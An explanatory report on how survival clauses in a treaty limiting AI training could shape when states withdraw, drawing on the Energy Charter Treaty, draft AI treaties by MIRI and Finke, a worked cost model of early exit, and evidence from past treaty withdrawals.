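# How survival clauses could affect when states leave an AI agreement

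## What a survival clause is and what makes an obligation survive

A survival clause is a treaty provision that keeps specified obligations binding on a state for a time after it withdraws. The best-known examples are in investment treaties, where lawyers also call it a sunset clause, although in domestic law a sunset clause usually makes a rule expire. In these treaties, the clause is meant to protect people who invested in a foreign country while the treaty was in force and would otherwise lose that protection on the day the host government left.

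States could write a similar clause into an agreement that limits or supervises the training of powerful artificial intelligence (AI). For instance, inspectors might keep their access to a model that a state trained as a member, even after that state leaves. The other parties would then have less to fear from a sudden exit. But the clause can also affect when a state chooses to leave. If the surviving obligations apply only to training done during membership, a government planning a large training run can avoid them by leaving first. It may also have reasons to underreport or delay training. The strength of these incentives depends largely on the trigger, meaning the fact that makes an obligation survive.

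### Withdrawal and survival in the Energy Charter Treaty

Withdrawal ends one state's membership of a treaty while the treaty continues among the others. The state first announces its withdrawal in writing. The notice period runs from that announcement to the exit date, when withdrawal takes legal effect. Until then, the state remains a full party with all its duties. If the treaty has a survival clause, the survival period starts on the exit date, and during it the former party must still meet the obligations listed in the clause. The surviving burden is what the former party spends or gives up to meet them.

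Article 47 of the Energy Charter Treaty, a 1994 multilateral agreement on energy trade and investment, has all of these parts. The *Council and Commission Decision of 23 September 1997* (1997), by which the European Communities approved the treaty, includes the text in an annex. A state may give notice once it has been a party for five years. Withdrawal takes effect one year after Portugal, the depositary (the government that keeps the treaty's records), receives the notice, or later if the state names a later date. The treaty continues to apply for 20 years from the exit date to investments that existed on that date. If Portugal received a notice on 1 March 2030, the state would leave on 1 March 2031 and the survival period would last until 1 March 2051.

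The cut-off is the exit date, not the date of the announcement. The Energy Charter Secretariat's *Written notifications of withdrawal from the Energy Charter Treaty*, a notice about three departures, gives the same cut-off in its one-sentence summary of the rule. An investor who builds a gas plant during the notice year is therefore protected for 20 years after the exit, while one who builds a plant the day after the exit date has no protection.

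Article 47 protects both foreign investments in the departing state and the departing state's investors abroad, so the remaining parties keep duties towards the state that left. But the treaty's protocols, which are side agreements to it, end for the departing state on the exit date. Drafters can therefore decide separately for each obligation whether it should outlast membership.

The survival period in bilateral investment treaties is usually between 10 and 20 years. It is 10 years in the United States' 2012 model treaty and 20 in Germany's 2008 model. Such periods suit pipelines and power stations, which take decades to earn back their cost. AI chips typically last only a few years, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute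 (MIRI) that contains a full draft treaty with commentary. If a treaty of that kind copied the 20-year period from investment law, inspectors would still be visiting machines that had been out of use for a decade or more.

### What lasts without a survival clause

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969 sets the default rules (FCDO, 1980). Under Article 70, the end of a treaty "releases the parties from any obligation further to perform the treaty", but it does not affect any right, obligation or legal situation of the parties that arose from carrying out the treaty before then. The same rules apply to a single state that withdraws from a multilateral treaty, from the date of its exit. Both rules hold "unless the treaty otherwise provides or the parties otherwise agree".

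If an AI agreement has no survival clause, a member that owes another member compensation for a breach still owes it after leaving. An inspection due the month after exit lapses, because it is further performance of the agreement. A harder case would arise if the parties had approved a ten-year monitoring plan for a particular model before the exit date. The departing state's lawyers would call the remaining visits further performance, while the other side would call the plan an obligation that already existed at exit. A survival clause settles the matter in advance. It is how the treaty "otherwise provides", and it keeps duties that would have lapsed in force for a stated period.

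Article 70 preserves only the rights "of the parties", which means states. A private company therefore cannot safely rely on this default rule, which is one reason investment treaties need an express survival clause. In an AI agreement, the beneficiaries would be the other governments, so they would start from a slightly stronger position than investors do, but still without any right to future inspections.

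Article 70 also allows parties to undo a survival clause by agreeing that it will not apply between them, which is called neutralisation. Under Article 68, a state that has given notice of its exit can revoke that notice at any time before the exit date. Giving notice is therefore reversible, unless the treaty requires the state to do something irreversible during the notice period.

### The activity that an AI agreement regulates

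A training run is the computation that produces an AI model. Many chips process data and adjust the model's weights (its internal numbers) until it performs well. Engineers measure the size of a run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are basic calculations. A compute threshold is a number of FLOP above which a rule applies, and a covered run is one large enough to fall under the agreement's rules.

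The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, has a treaty text parallel to the one in the MIRI paper. Article IV of the website's text bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training runs (further training of an existing model) above 10²³ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP must be reported in advance and approved, and smaller runs are not subject to oversight. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the limit for training runs.

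A declaration is a state's report of its covered activity. Under Article IV, it includes the training code and an estimate of the total FLOP, and the state must give the agency's staff supervised access to the data. The run counts as approved if the agency does not respond within 30 days, though it can extend this deadline. Under-declaration means reporting fewer or smaller covered activities than took place.

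In an inspection, outsiders check what a state has declared or may have left out. The draft in the MIRI paper provides for continuous on-site verification at declared sites and challenge inspections of suspected sites, to which the state must grant access within 24 hours. These rules burden a member whenever it trains a large model, because it has to wait for approval, show its code to foreigners and may have to pause the run if the agency orders it.

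### What can serve as a trigger

Under an activity-based clause, each covered run that a state carries out as a party adds to what it owes after exit, and a state that carried out none owes nothing. Article 47 of the Energy Charter Treaty follows this pattern, but there private investors decide whether to invest, and the host state bears the consequences. In an AI agreement, the state that would bear the surviving burden also carries out the run or has authority over the company that does, so it has much more control over how large the burden is and when it arises.

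A survival clause can instead depend on what a state possesses on the exit date, such as chips or trained models. The MIRI paper defines a covered chip cluster as one with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. A state that has such a cluster on the exit date would remain bound even if it had never used the chips for a covered run, though it could sell them or move them abroad before then. Possession of a model is harder to verify because a model is a file that anyone with access can copy. A state can claim to have deleted it, and other parties will have trouble checking the claim.

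Former membership alone can trigger a survival clause. Such a status-based clause binds every former party, whatever it did as a member. A state's choices about training don't change whether the obligations apply, and leaving early only makes the survival period start sooner. The only sure way for a state to avoid the obligations is never to join, and drafters have to take that into account.

Finally, an obligation can survive because a proceeding was already open when the state left. Under the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court, a state that leaves must still cooperate in investigations and proceedings that began before its exit date, if it had a duty to cooperate in them. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) describes a related rule in the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, under which a state that is party to an armed conflict remains bound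 until the conflict ends. For AI, the proceeding might be a challenge inspection or a dispute about an undeclared run. A government hiding a violation would want to leave before anyone opened a case. A long notice period makes this harder, because the announcement may prompt other states to investigate, and they then have months to open a case.

### The exit terms in existing drafts

Article XV of the MIRI draft sets no end date for the agreement. It allows a state to withdraw, with 12 months' notice, if "extraordinary events" related to the agreement's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests, wording also used in arms control treaties. During that time, the state must help to certify that after it leaves it will be unable to train or deploy dangerous AI systems, including superintelligence, defined in the paper as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The state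 must also move all covered chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment out of its territory or make them permanently inoperable.

The two published texts set the same terms but assign supervision to different bodies. Under Article XV of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the departing state notifies a new international agency, the ISIA, and works under its oversight. The version of the paper current in May 2026 gives this role to a Coalition Technical Body and the members of an Executive Council, initially the United States and China. If China withdrew, American officials would help certify that it had given up its chips, and Chinese officials would do the same if the United States withdrew. Article XV does not specify what happens to the Council's role when the departing state is a member.

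Finke's more modest proposal assumes an upper limit on training compute, with the NATO members and China as parties, and addresses how that limit should end. Finke recommends a term of five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the limit. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A state could withdraw earlier because of extraordinary events, on four months' notice.

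Finke bases the four-month notice period on a scenario in which a state outside the agreement, previously far behind, acquires enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit and begins to build a data centre for them. Members need to be free to train again before that state catches up, and the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months. This notice period is relatively short for a treaty, and only about 28 per cent of the 86 agreements in a data set by Barbara Koremenos and Allison Nau have one of four months or less. Without such an outside state, Finke would recommend no withdrawal clause at all.

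The table sorts these terms by the fact that sets each of them off.

| Exit term | Draft | When it applies | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help in certifying that the state cannot train or deploy dangerous systems | Scher and colleagues; If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | 12-month notice period | The decision to withdraw |
| Removal or permanent disabling of chip clusters and chip-making equipment | Scher and colleagues; If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | 12-month notice period | Possession |
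| Exposure to protective action | Scher and colleagues; If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | After the exit date, with no time limit | Evidence of current work towards superintelligence |
| Notice based on extraordinary events | Finke | Four months before the exit date | The decision to withdraw |

The MIRI draft relies almost entirely on the notice period. A state that complied would reach its exit date without the hardware for a large training run, so a survival clause would have little left to regulate. Compliance would also make the notice much harder to reverse than Article 68 of the Vienna Convention suggests. The state could legally revoke its notice in the tenth month, but it may have destroyed its chips by then.

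After a state leaves, parties to the agreement may still take protective actions against it if they have credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence. The same rule applies to members and to states that never joined. Under Article XII of the draft, these actions range from cyber operations against AI projects to military strikes on data centres as a last resort. A state's former membership and past training runs do not add to its exposure. Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent the sanctions that the UN Security Council imposed on North Korea after its 2006 nuclear test, when the country had already announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The precedent fits this kind of exposure but only weakly supports a survival clause, because the sanctions rested on the Council's own powers, not on a duty left over from the treaty.

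Other articles of the draft reduce in advance what a departing state could take with it. The Executive Council may cap annual chip production, partly to stop a state from stockpiling chips and then withdrawing. The Council must also approve transfers of chip-making equipment between members by consensus, and its decision depends on the risk that the recipient will leave.

The exit terms in MIRI's draft are best read as a first proposal about what an exit would have to achieve. In its commentary, MIRI writes that the duties during the notice period go beyond what it readily finds in past withdrawal provisions. It also concedes that barriers to withdrawal are hard to make effective, citing North Korea, which accepted sanctions and carried on. One co-author has said in public discussion of the draft that he lacks expertise on this point, has little confidence in the particular withdrawal terms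 and would expect much negotiation over them.

Neither the MIRI draft nor Finke's proposal contains an activity-based clause, though other drafts might. As for agreements in force, Finke wrote in July 2026 that efforts toward an international agreement on AI development were still at a very early stage. Arguments for and against such a clause have to rest on reasoning about incentives and on experience with other treaties.

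### Why the trigger matters less under a ban

An activity-based clause needs lawful activity to apply to, and there would be little of it under the MIRI draft. The draft bans the largest training runs, and a state that carried one out in secret would be unlikely to declare it and open it to inspection after exit. The clause could apply to the approved runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. It could also apply to the exceptions that the Executive Council can authorise by a two-thirds majority in the book's version, for example for medical technology or self-driving vehicles. Few governments would leave a treaty to escape later inspections of runs like these. A government that wanted to leave would more likely do so because of the ban itself, in order to carry out larger training runs than the treaty allows.

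If an agreement instead permits large runs on condition that states declare them and accept inspection, members build up a record of covered runs, each with obligations attached, and the date a state leaves determines which of its runs are on that record. A ban can also turn into this kind of agreement over time. Finke expects the compute limit to rise in steps. If the parties kept conditions on the runs that each step newly permitted, a survival clause that hardly mattered at signing could matter a great deal ten years later, even with the same wording.

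### An example clause

The following invented case is of the conditional kind. An agreement permits covered runs if the state declares them and accepts inspections and limits on the resulting model. Its withdrawal article requires 12 months' notice and contains this clause:

> For five years from the exit date, a Party that withdraws shall continue to accept inspection of each model that resulted from a covered run in its jurisdiction while it was a Party, and to observe the agreed limits on each such model.

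Each covered run places a burden of 5 units on a member through inspections and limits. A unit is a common measure of money, lost time and lost secrecy. If the member later withdraws, each covered run from its time as a member leaves a surviving burden of 4 units a year for 5 years, or 20 units in total. Two such runs leave 40. The amounts make the arithmetic easy and do not come from any real treaty.

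The five years start on the exit date for every model, regardless of its age. If the state gives notice on 1 January 2030, it leaves on 1 January 2031 and its last obligations end on 1 January 2036. A covered run in September 2030 counts in full because the state is still a party during the notice period, but the same run in February 2031 falls outside the clause.

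## Calculating whether a state gains by leaving before it trains

A government that is planning a covered run and thinks it may one day leave the agreement has two main options. It can train as a member, accept the inspections and decide later whether to leave. Or it can give notice now, wait for the exit date and train outside the agreement. The second option keeps the new runs free of the obligations that survive withdrawal, but the government must delay training and give up membership. Which option is better for the government depends on eight quantities.

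| Symbol | Meaning | Example value |
|---|---|---|
| k | Covered runs the state would carry out as a member before it might leave | 1 or 3 |
| q | Chance that the state leaves later anyway | Varies |
| m | Burden per run during membership | 5 |
| b | Surviving burden per run and year | 4 |
| T | Survival period in years | 5 |
| d | Cost of each month's delay | 1 |
| N | Notice period in months | 12 |
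| M | Value of staying a member | 30 |

A state that trains as a member pays km whatever happens afterwards. With probability q it later leaves and owes bT for each run, which adds kqbT to its expected costs. With probability 1 − q it stays and keeps M. A state that leaves first pays dN for the delay and loses M for certain, but avoids both kinds of burden on its new runs. Leaving first therefore pays when

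k(m + qbT) > dN + (1 − q)M

The left side is what the state avoids by leaving early, and the right side is what it gives up. M is multiplied by 1 − q because a state that would have left later would have lost M anyway.

Since d is 1 in the example, one unit is worth one month's delay, so the other values can be estimated in months of delay. Setting m at 5 means that the government would accept five months' delay to keep one training run free of the agreement's rules. The 30-day review in the treaty text of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would account for about one of those five units. The agency can also ask for copies of the model during training and for the finished model, so the loss of secrecy could easily account for the rest. M covers whatever a member gets that an outsider does not. Scher and colleagues mention security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, as well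 as economic sanctions against states that stay out.

The chance of leaving, q, is the hardest value to estimate, partly because the government itself may not know it. The estimate should cover the whole period in which the state could still leave and face obligations from these runs, including after the next election.

### Working the example

With one planned run and no survival clause, the left side is 5 and the right side is 42 − 30q. Even a state certain to leave would lose 12 from the delay and avoid a burden of only 5, so no state gains by leaving first. With the clause, the condition becomes 5 + 20q > 42 − 30q, and a state gains by leaving first if q exceeds 0.74.

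Three planned runs raise the burden of membership to 15. Without the clause, a state would leave before training only if q exceeded 0.90. The clause adds 60q to the left side, which lowers the threshold to 0.30.

The table gives the same threshold for other survival and notice periods. The four-month row uses the notice period that Finke recommends.

| Terms | One run, no clause | One run, with clause | Three runs, no clause | Three runs, with clause |
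|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 5 years, N = 12 months | Never | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| T = 10 years, N = 12 months | Never | 0.53 | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| T = 5 years, N = 24 months | Never | 0.98 | Never | 0.43 |
| T = 5 years, N = 4 months | 0.97 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.21 |

Doubling the survival period makes early exit attractive to a state with one run and a roughly even chance of leaving. Doubling the notice period almost removes the incentive for a state with one run. With three runs, a state still gains by leaving first at a q of 0.43, up from the original 0.30 but well below certainty. A drafter who wants a long survival period can offset part of its effect with a long notice period, but this works less well when a state has several runs ahead.

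### Which states the clause affects

The clause adds kqbT to the left side of the inequality, so its effect grows with both the number of runs and the chance of leaving. A state with one run and a 0.1 chance of leaving has an expected surviving burden of 2 units, which will hardly change its plans. With three runs and a 0.8 chance of leaving, the expected burden is 48 units. The clause mainly changes the plans of states that are already likely to leave and have several runs ahead of them.

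A state with three runs and a q above 0.90 would leave before training even without the survival clause. With nine runs, the burden of membership is 45, more than the delay and the value of membership combined, so the state would leave at any q. To keep such a state in, a drafter would have to make membership more attractive, since changing the survival clause would not be enough.

The threshold shows whether a state gains, and the difference between the two sides shows how much. At a q of 0.9, a state with one run gains 8 units by leaving before it trains, and a state with three runs gains 54. Diplomatic embarrassment could outweigh a gain of 8 units, but 54 units equals four and a half years' delay.

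The inequality omits burdens from past runs because a state that is certain to leave will bear them whenever it goes. If it trained two models as a member, it will bear 40 units whether it leaves now or later, and only future runs add to that. But a state that might stay would turn a possible burden into a definite one by leaving now, which adds (1 − q) × 40 to the burden of leaving. With three runs ahead, this raises the threshold for q from 0.30 to 0.52. The true figure lies between the two, because a state that stays also has to let inspectors examine its old models. Past runs can therefore deter an undecided member from leaving, but not a government that has already decided to leave.

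### When the survival period starts

The example clause binds a state for five years after it exits, so a state that leaves in January 2031 stays bound until January 2036. If it waits until January 2034 to leave, it stays bound until January 2039. Each extra year of membership delays the end of its obligations by a year, so a state that is sure to leave at some point does better to leave early.

Drafters could instead count the five years from each run. The obligations on a model trained in September 2030 would then end in September 2035 whether or not the state had left, so each year of membership after a run would use up a year of the period. If the state would otherwise leave three years after its runs, only two years of surviving burden remain, or 8 units per run, and the thresholds for leaving before training rise to 0.97 for one run and 0.50 for three. If it would otherwise leave after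 five years or more, the clause doesn't affect this choice. Under this rule, a state can gain by leaving later, and may stay just long enough for its obligations to run out.

The starting date also determines how much a state that trains regularly owes when it leaves. Suppose a state carries out one covered run a year for ten years and leaves just after the tenth. If the period is counted from exit, it owes 20 units for each run, or 200 in total. If the period is counted from each run, the obligations from the five oldest runs have expired and the others have between one and five years left, so it owes 60. That total would stay at 60 however long the state remained a member.

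### What the model leaves out

A state could also give notice and train during the notice period, which neither of the two plans compared here includes. It would then lose 25 units for certain from a single run, 5 as a member and 20 afterwards, compared with 12 if it waited. Without the clause, it would lose only 5 from the same run and would train at once. So the clause may change what a state does in its last year as a member even where it doesn't change the decision to leave.

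The model also assumes that a former party bears the full surviving burden. A government that leaves to escape inspections may refuse to admit inspectors afterwards, and its burden is then whatever the other parties can impose on it for refusing. Governments also tend to give less weight to burdens that will fall on their successors. If together these halve the surviving burden as the government sees it, the thresholds rise to 0.93 for one run and 0.45 for three. If nobody expects to enforce a clause, it gives states little reason to leave early but also does little to reassure the other parties.

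The example treats q and M as independent, although a state that gets little from membership is also more likely to leave. If M is 15 instead of 30, the thresholds fall to 0.63 and 0.16. Other parties can also change M, for instance by threatening to leave.

Finally, the second plan works only if the state can train after it leaves. A state that complied with the withdrawal article in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would have no chip clusters left. It would have to buy new ones, probably against the other parties' opposition, and the delay would be much longer than N.

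### What a year's delay costs

The notice period delays a run only if the run would have started before the exit date. A government that expects a data centre to be ready in nine months can give notice today and lose only three months of training. With dN at 3 instead of 12, the thresholds fall to 0.56 for one run and 0.20 for three. The state loses little by giving notice as a precaution, as long as it can still revoke it. An estimate of the incentive should therefore count only the months between the next planned run and the exit date, which may be fewer than 12.

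How far a state falls behind with each lost month depends first on how fast others advance. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, combines many tests into one capabilities index. The best score on it has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. By June 2026, seven later models had set new records, and the highest score was about 162. A developer that matched GPT-5 in August 2025 but did no large training runs over those ten months would have ended about 12 points behind, unless it could improve its existing models by other means.

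Progress may have sped up since then. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining research at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (The Indian Express) reports that METR found scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. If d was 1 at the earlier pace and rises in proportion, a one-month delay now loses a state almost 2 units, and the thresholds are close to those for a 24-month notice period. *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) gives METR's wider range for the acceleration, 1.3 to 3 times. At the lower end, the thresholds are 0.81 for one run and 0.34 for three. At the upper end, a state never gains by leaving first for one run, but it gains above a threshold of 0.57 for three.

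These figures come from a single company, which removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. METR also warned that the index measures tasks that are easy to check and could exaggerate the real improvement. Faster progress also raises m, because part of that burden is time spent waiting for approval. The increase in m offsets some of the effect on the threshold.

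Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that test results exaggerate what AI can do in practice. Using internal data from OpenAI, he reports that the length of the real research tasks its systems completed 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than well-known forecasts implied. If he is right, a state loses less from a year's delay than the index suggests, and gains by leaving first at a lower q. In METR's own update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that such capabilities are also getting harder to measure. A drafter should try several values of d instead of relying on one.

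#### How long a lead lasts

GPT-4 topped the capabilities index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports 17 changes of leader since February 2024, with a median lead of about seven weeks. For a company whose customers move to the best available model, a 12-month wait is as long as about seven median leads, which raises d and makes early exit less attractive.

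Short leads also reduce the surviving burden. Inspectors who examine a model four years after its release will learn less that a competitor could use than they would have in the first months. If b starts at 4 and halves each year, the burden over five years is 7.75 units per run instead of 20, and the thresholds rise to 0.98 for one run and 0.51 for three. Extending the period to ten years then adds only about a quarter of a unit, so the large effect of a longer T in the table almost disappears. That effect would remain if the obligations covered methods that the state still used in its newer models.

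Leads between countries last longer. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed the US frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* suggests that limits on chips and on copying from American models could widen the gap to nine months. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A 12-month wait would be longer than all of these except the 14-month gap.

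The United States may therefore lose more from each month of delay once its lead runs out. If it loses 1 unit in each of the first seven months and 3 in each later month, it loses 22 units by waiting a year instead of 12. The threshold rises to 0.94 for one run and 0.41 for three. A four-month notice period would end before the monthly loss increases.

A pause by the leader would also slow its followers. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese AI is six to seven months behind American AI, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if Chinese developers could not follow American work. One way to follow it is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) likewise separate what a follower develops itself from what it derives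 from the leader. They argue that the gap during a slowdown matters more than today's gap. If the leader releases no new models during a pause, the follower has less to copy, so the lead shrinks by less than the length of the pause.

A following state can wait for a different reason. Other developers keep working, and it can use some of their results more cheaply later. The best models whose weights anyone can download have lagged the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI. A state that stops large training runs can still use these models during its notice period, as long as their developers keep releasing them. This lowers d, so a follower may leave before it trains even at a value of q that would keep the leader in the agreement.

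Governments may not base their decisions on such measurements. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, as saying that with a lead of six to nine months "every month counts". Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large a lead would allow a slowdown, got no clear answer, and argues that the answer depends more on perceived threats than on tests. Predicting whether a state will leave therefore requires the value of d that its government believes, which in Washington is probably higher than the measured gap alone would justify.

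#### Training later can be cheaper

Waiting also has a benefit, because a later run can use better chips and methods. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run* uses a simple model to explain the trade-off. A developer with a fixed deadline buys chips at time S and trains until the deadline D. The computation it gets per dollar is (D − S) × H(S), where H(S) is the efficiency of the chips on sale at S. Starting later gives the developer better chips but less time to use them. If efficiency grows at a constant rate g, the best length for the run is 1/g. If only hardware improves, g is about 0.28 a year and the best length is 42.6 months. The post casts doubt on the limits on run length that such models predict, but the trade-off exists even if developers don't follow those limits exactly.

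Epoch AI also includes better algorithms, which it estimates reduce the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 3 a year. It estimates that hardware delivers 1.35 times as much computation per dollar each year. Together these give a factor of about 4, which corresponds to a g of 1.4 and a best run length of 8.6 months. Training time for frontier models has grown by a factor of 1.4 a year and would reach this length around May 2027, with estimates ranging from August 2025 to September 2029.

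On these figures, a 12-month notice period does almost no harm to a government that wants the best model it can get by a date about 21 months away, since it would do best to wait a year before starting the run anyway. A government that wants a model as soon as possible still loses the full 12 months, but it saves money. A run that would cost 8 units in computing today would cost about 2 after a year. The saving of 6 halves the net loss from waiting, and the threshold for one run falls from 0.74 to 0.62. The saving shrinks if the best new methods stay secret inside other countries' companies, or if the state's own researchers need large runs to find them.

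Better algorithms may also remove the reason to leave. A training run that takes twice the agreement's compute threshold today may need only a third as much computation a year later, so it could fall below the threshold if the threshold stays fixed. The state could then train as a member without declaring a covered run, which lowers k.

This evidence leaves d uncertain by a factor of two or more in either direction, which matters most for a state with a single run. In the example, such a state never gains by leaving first if d exceeds about 2.1, whereas for a state with three runs d would have to exceed 6.25. Counting a state's planned runs may therefore improve an estimate more than refining the monthly cost of delay. The number of runs can also grow quickly. According to The Indian Express, three internal Anthropic models described in METR's report finished training between July and October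 2026. If all three counted as covered runs, a government with one such developer in its territory would reach a k of 3 in about four months.

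## Checking the calculation against past withdrawals

If states respond to surviving obligations as the calculation predicts, some should have left earlier treaties early enough to limit what would bind them afterwards. The date of an exit is weak evidence of this on its own, because any exit will come shortly before some event and governments usually have several reasons to leave. The evidence is stronger when a minister's statement or an official document connects the date to the obligation.

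### Italy and the Energy Charter Treaty

Italy gave notice of its withdrawal from the Energy Charter Treaty in December 2014 and left on 1 January 2016. The survival clause protects investments that existed on that date until the start of 2036. The government presented the exit as a way to save membership fees.

Leaving the treaty could hardly have protected Italy from investors' claims over solar subsidies, even if avoiding such claims was a second motive. Italy had cut subsidies it had originally offered to solar plants for 20 years, and foreign investors claimed compensation before arbitration tribunals, as the treaty allows. In a study of survival clauses, the European Parliament (2022) describes one of these cases, Greentech and NovEnergia v. Italy. The tribunal held that a state may change its laws but must compensate an investor to whom it gave express assurances. Italy had closed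 its main subsidy scheme to new plants in July 2013, so most of the plants in question already existed when it gave notice, and the survival clause covered them.

Investors kept filing claims after the exit date. ClientEarth's *Energy Charter Treaty Reform* reports at least seven by mid-2021 that relied on the survival clause, totalling more than $400 million. The best known came from Rockhopper, a British oil company that acquired the Ombrina Mare field off Italy's Adriatic coast in 2014. A law banning oil and gas projects within 12 nautical miles of the coast came into force on 1 January 2016, the day Italy left the treaty, and the government refused Rockhopper's production licence a few weeks later. The company filed its claim in 2017, and in August 2022 a tribunal awarded it €190 million plus interest. A review committee annulled the award in June 2025 on grounds unrelated to the survival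 clause, so Rockhopper can resubmit its claim to a new tribunal.

The shared date was probably a coincidence, not planned. The ban was part of the annual budget law, which normally takes effect on 1 January, and Italy's notice had reached the depositary on the last day of 2014. The timing also gave Italy no advantage, because protection depends on when the company invested, not on when the government acts against it.

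### The later exits

From October 2022, seven EU countries announced plans to leave the Energy Charter Treaty. Eckes, Main-Klingst and Schaugg, in *EU withdrawal from the Energy Charter Treaty is inevitable*, attribute this to inadequate reform of the treaty. Baldon and Braoudakis (2022), in *Summary Analysis*, point to its conflict with the EU's climate objectives. The potential cost of companies' claims against governments also mattered. ClientEarth reports that in 2021 two German companies, RWE and Uniper, claimed more than €3.5 billion from the Netherlands over its plan to phase out coal power by 2030. Both later dropped their claims, but other governments had seen how much membership could cost them.

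In July 2023 the European Commission announced that it would coordinate a joint exit. Jackson, in *What next for the Energy Charter Treaty?*, warned at the time that the survival clause would continue to threaten climate policy. France, Germany and Poland left that December, the United Kingdom in April 2025 and the EU itself on 28 June 2025. As of October 2026, the EU is in the second year of a survival period that lasts until June 2045, and Italy has more than nine years left in its own. Until these periods end, investors can bring claims over their older investments, except where the states concerned have neutralised the clause.

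None of the stated reasons is about when to leave. A government that mainly wanted to keep new investments from gaining protection would have given notice as soon as it decided the treaty was harmful. The EU instead spent years negotiating a reform and left about 18 months after its largest members.

### Whether leaving sooner helps

The European Parliament study had nevertheless given two reasons for an early exit, under the heading "Withdrawal the sooner the better?" Investments made after the exit date get no protection, and the 20-year survival period starts earlier. The study also advises governments to examine the alternatives before committing themselves to those 20 years.

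OpenExp's *Modernisation of the Energy Charter Treaty*, a 2020 report that is highly critical of the treaty, estimates that in January 2020 the treaty protected €870 billion of fossil fuel assets that climate policy would make worthless. If protection continued, that figure would rise to at least €2.15 trillion by 2050, and carbon dioxide emissions from protected investments would rise from 87 to 216 billion tonnes over the same period. Spread evenly over 31 years, these increases are about €41 billion and 4.2 billion tonnes a year, each just under 5 per cent of its 2020 level.

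These totals cover all members and assume that investment continues much as it did from 2013 to 2019. They also show that a single year matters little when the existing stock is large. If every member had separately given notice in January 2020, the €870 billion would still have been protected until 2041. *A Moral Holiday*, a commentary from the European Society of International Law, calls withdrawal mostly symbolic, with little practical legal effect.

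A training programme can grow faster than a stock of power stations. In the earlier example, a third run within the year raises a state's surviving burden by half, from 40 to 60 units. That state has a much stronger reason to withdraw quickly than the members of the Energy Charter Treaty did.

States also had a reason to stay. Under the EU's proposed reform of the treaty, as ClientEarth describes it, existing fossil fuel investments would have lost protection ten years after the reform entered into force. New ones would have lost it immediately, apart from certain gas projects. A state that gave notice to withdraw would have stayed bound for 21 years, one as a member and 20 under the survival clause. Staying would therefore have ended protection of existing investments sooner if the reform took less than 11 years to enter into force.

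Any amendment needed unanimity, and OpenExp notes that Japan wanted no changes. ClientEarth thought both routes too slow for the climate goals that the members had accepted. Still, the members adopted a reform in December 2024. For the EU, the agreed text would have ended protection of existing fossil fuel investments by the end of 2040 at the latest, four and a half years before the EU's survival period ends. Because the survival period lasts 20 years, only a state that left before the end of 2020 could end that protection sooner by leaving than under the reform. Italy is the only member that left in time, and it gave quite different reasons.

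The comparison covers only old fossil fuel investments. The EU's exit also stopped new investments of other kinds from gaining protection. But the EU accepted the full 20-year survival period just as the remaining members were agreeing on a shorter one. A state that left an AI agreement while the others were discussing a shorter survival period would take the same risk, because it would still be bound by the old terms.

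### Clause length and the way treaties end

Wu (2024), in *Strategized Exit*, examined 473 bilateral investment treaties across 112 countries and 50 years. In 160 of them, one party had ended the treaty on its own, which activates the survival clause. Wu used logistic regression to estimate how the length of the survival period, from 0 to 20 years, affected the odds that a treaty ended this way rather than by agreement or replacement with a new treaty. The odds are the chance that an outcome happens divided by the chance that it does not. Wu controlled for economic growth, past investment disputes and the gap in economic strength between the two countries.

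One-sided termination was more common where the survival period was longer. In the simplest model the coefficient is 0.087 per year, so each extra year raises the odds by about 9 per cent. A period of 20 years instead of 10 would multiply the odds by about 2.4, though the margin of error runs from almost no effect to a factor of more than five. The coefficient is positive in all five models, but it is no longer statistically significant at the 5 per cent level when Wu adds a control for treaties between two EU members.

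According to the paper's text, the odds rise by 2.25 per cent for each extra year, a much smaller effect than the one in its table. The 2.25 may instead be a change in probability in percentage points, which would roughly fit the coefficients. Wu also concludes that clause length matters most in countries with slow growth, but the coefficient for that interaction is not significant in any model.

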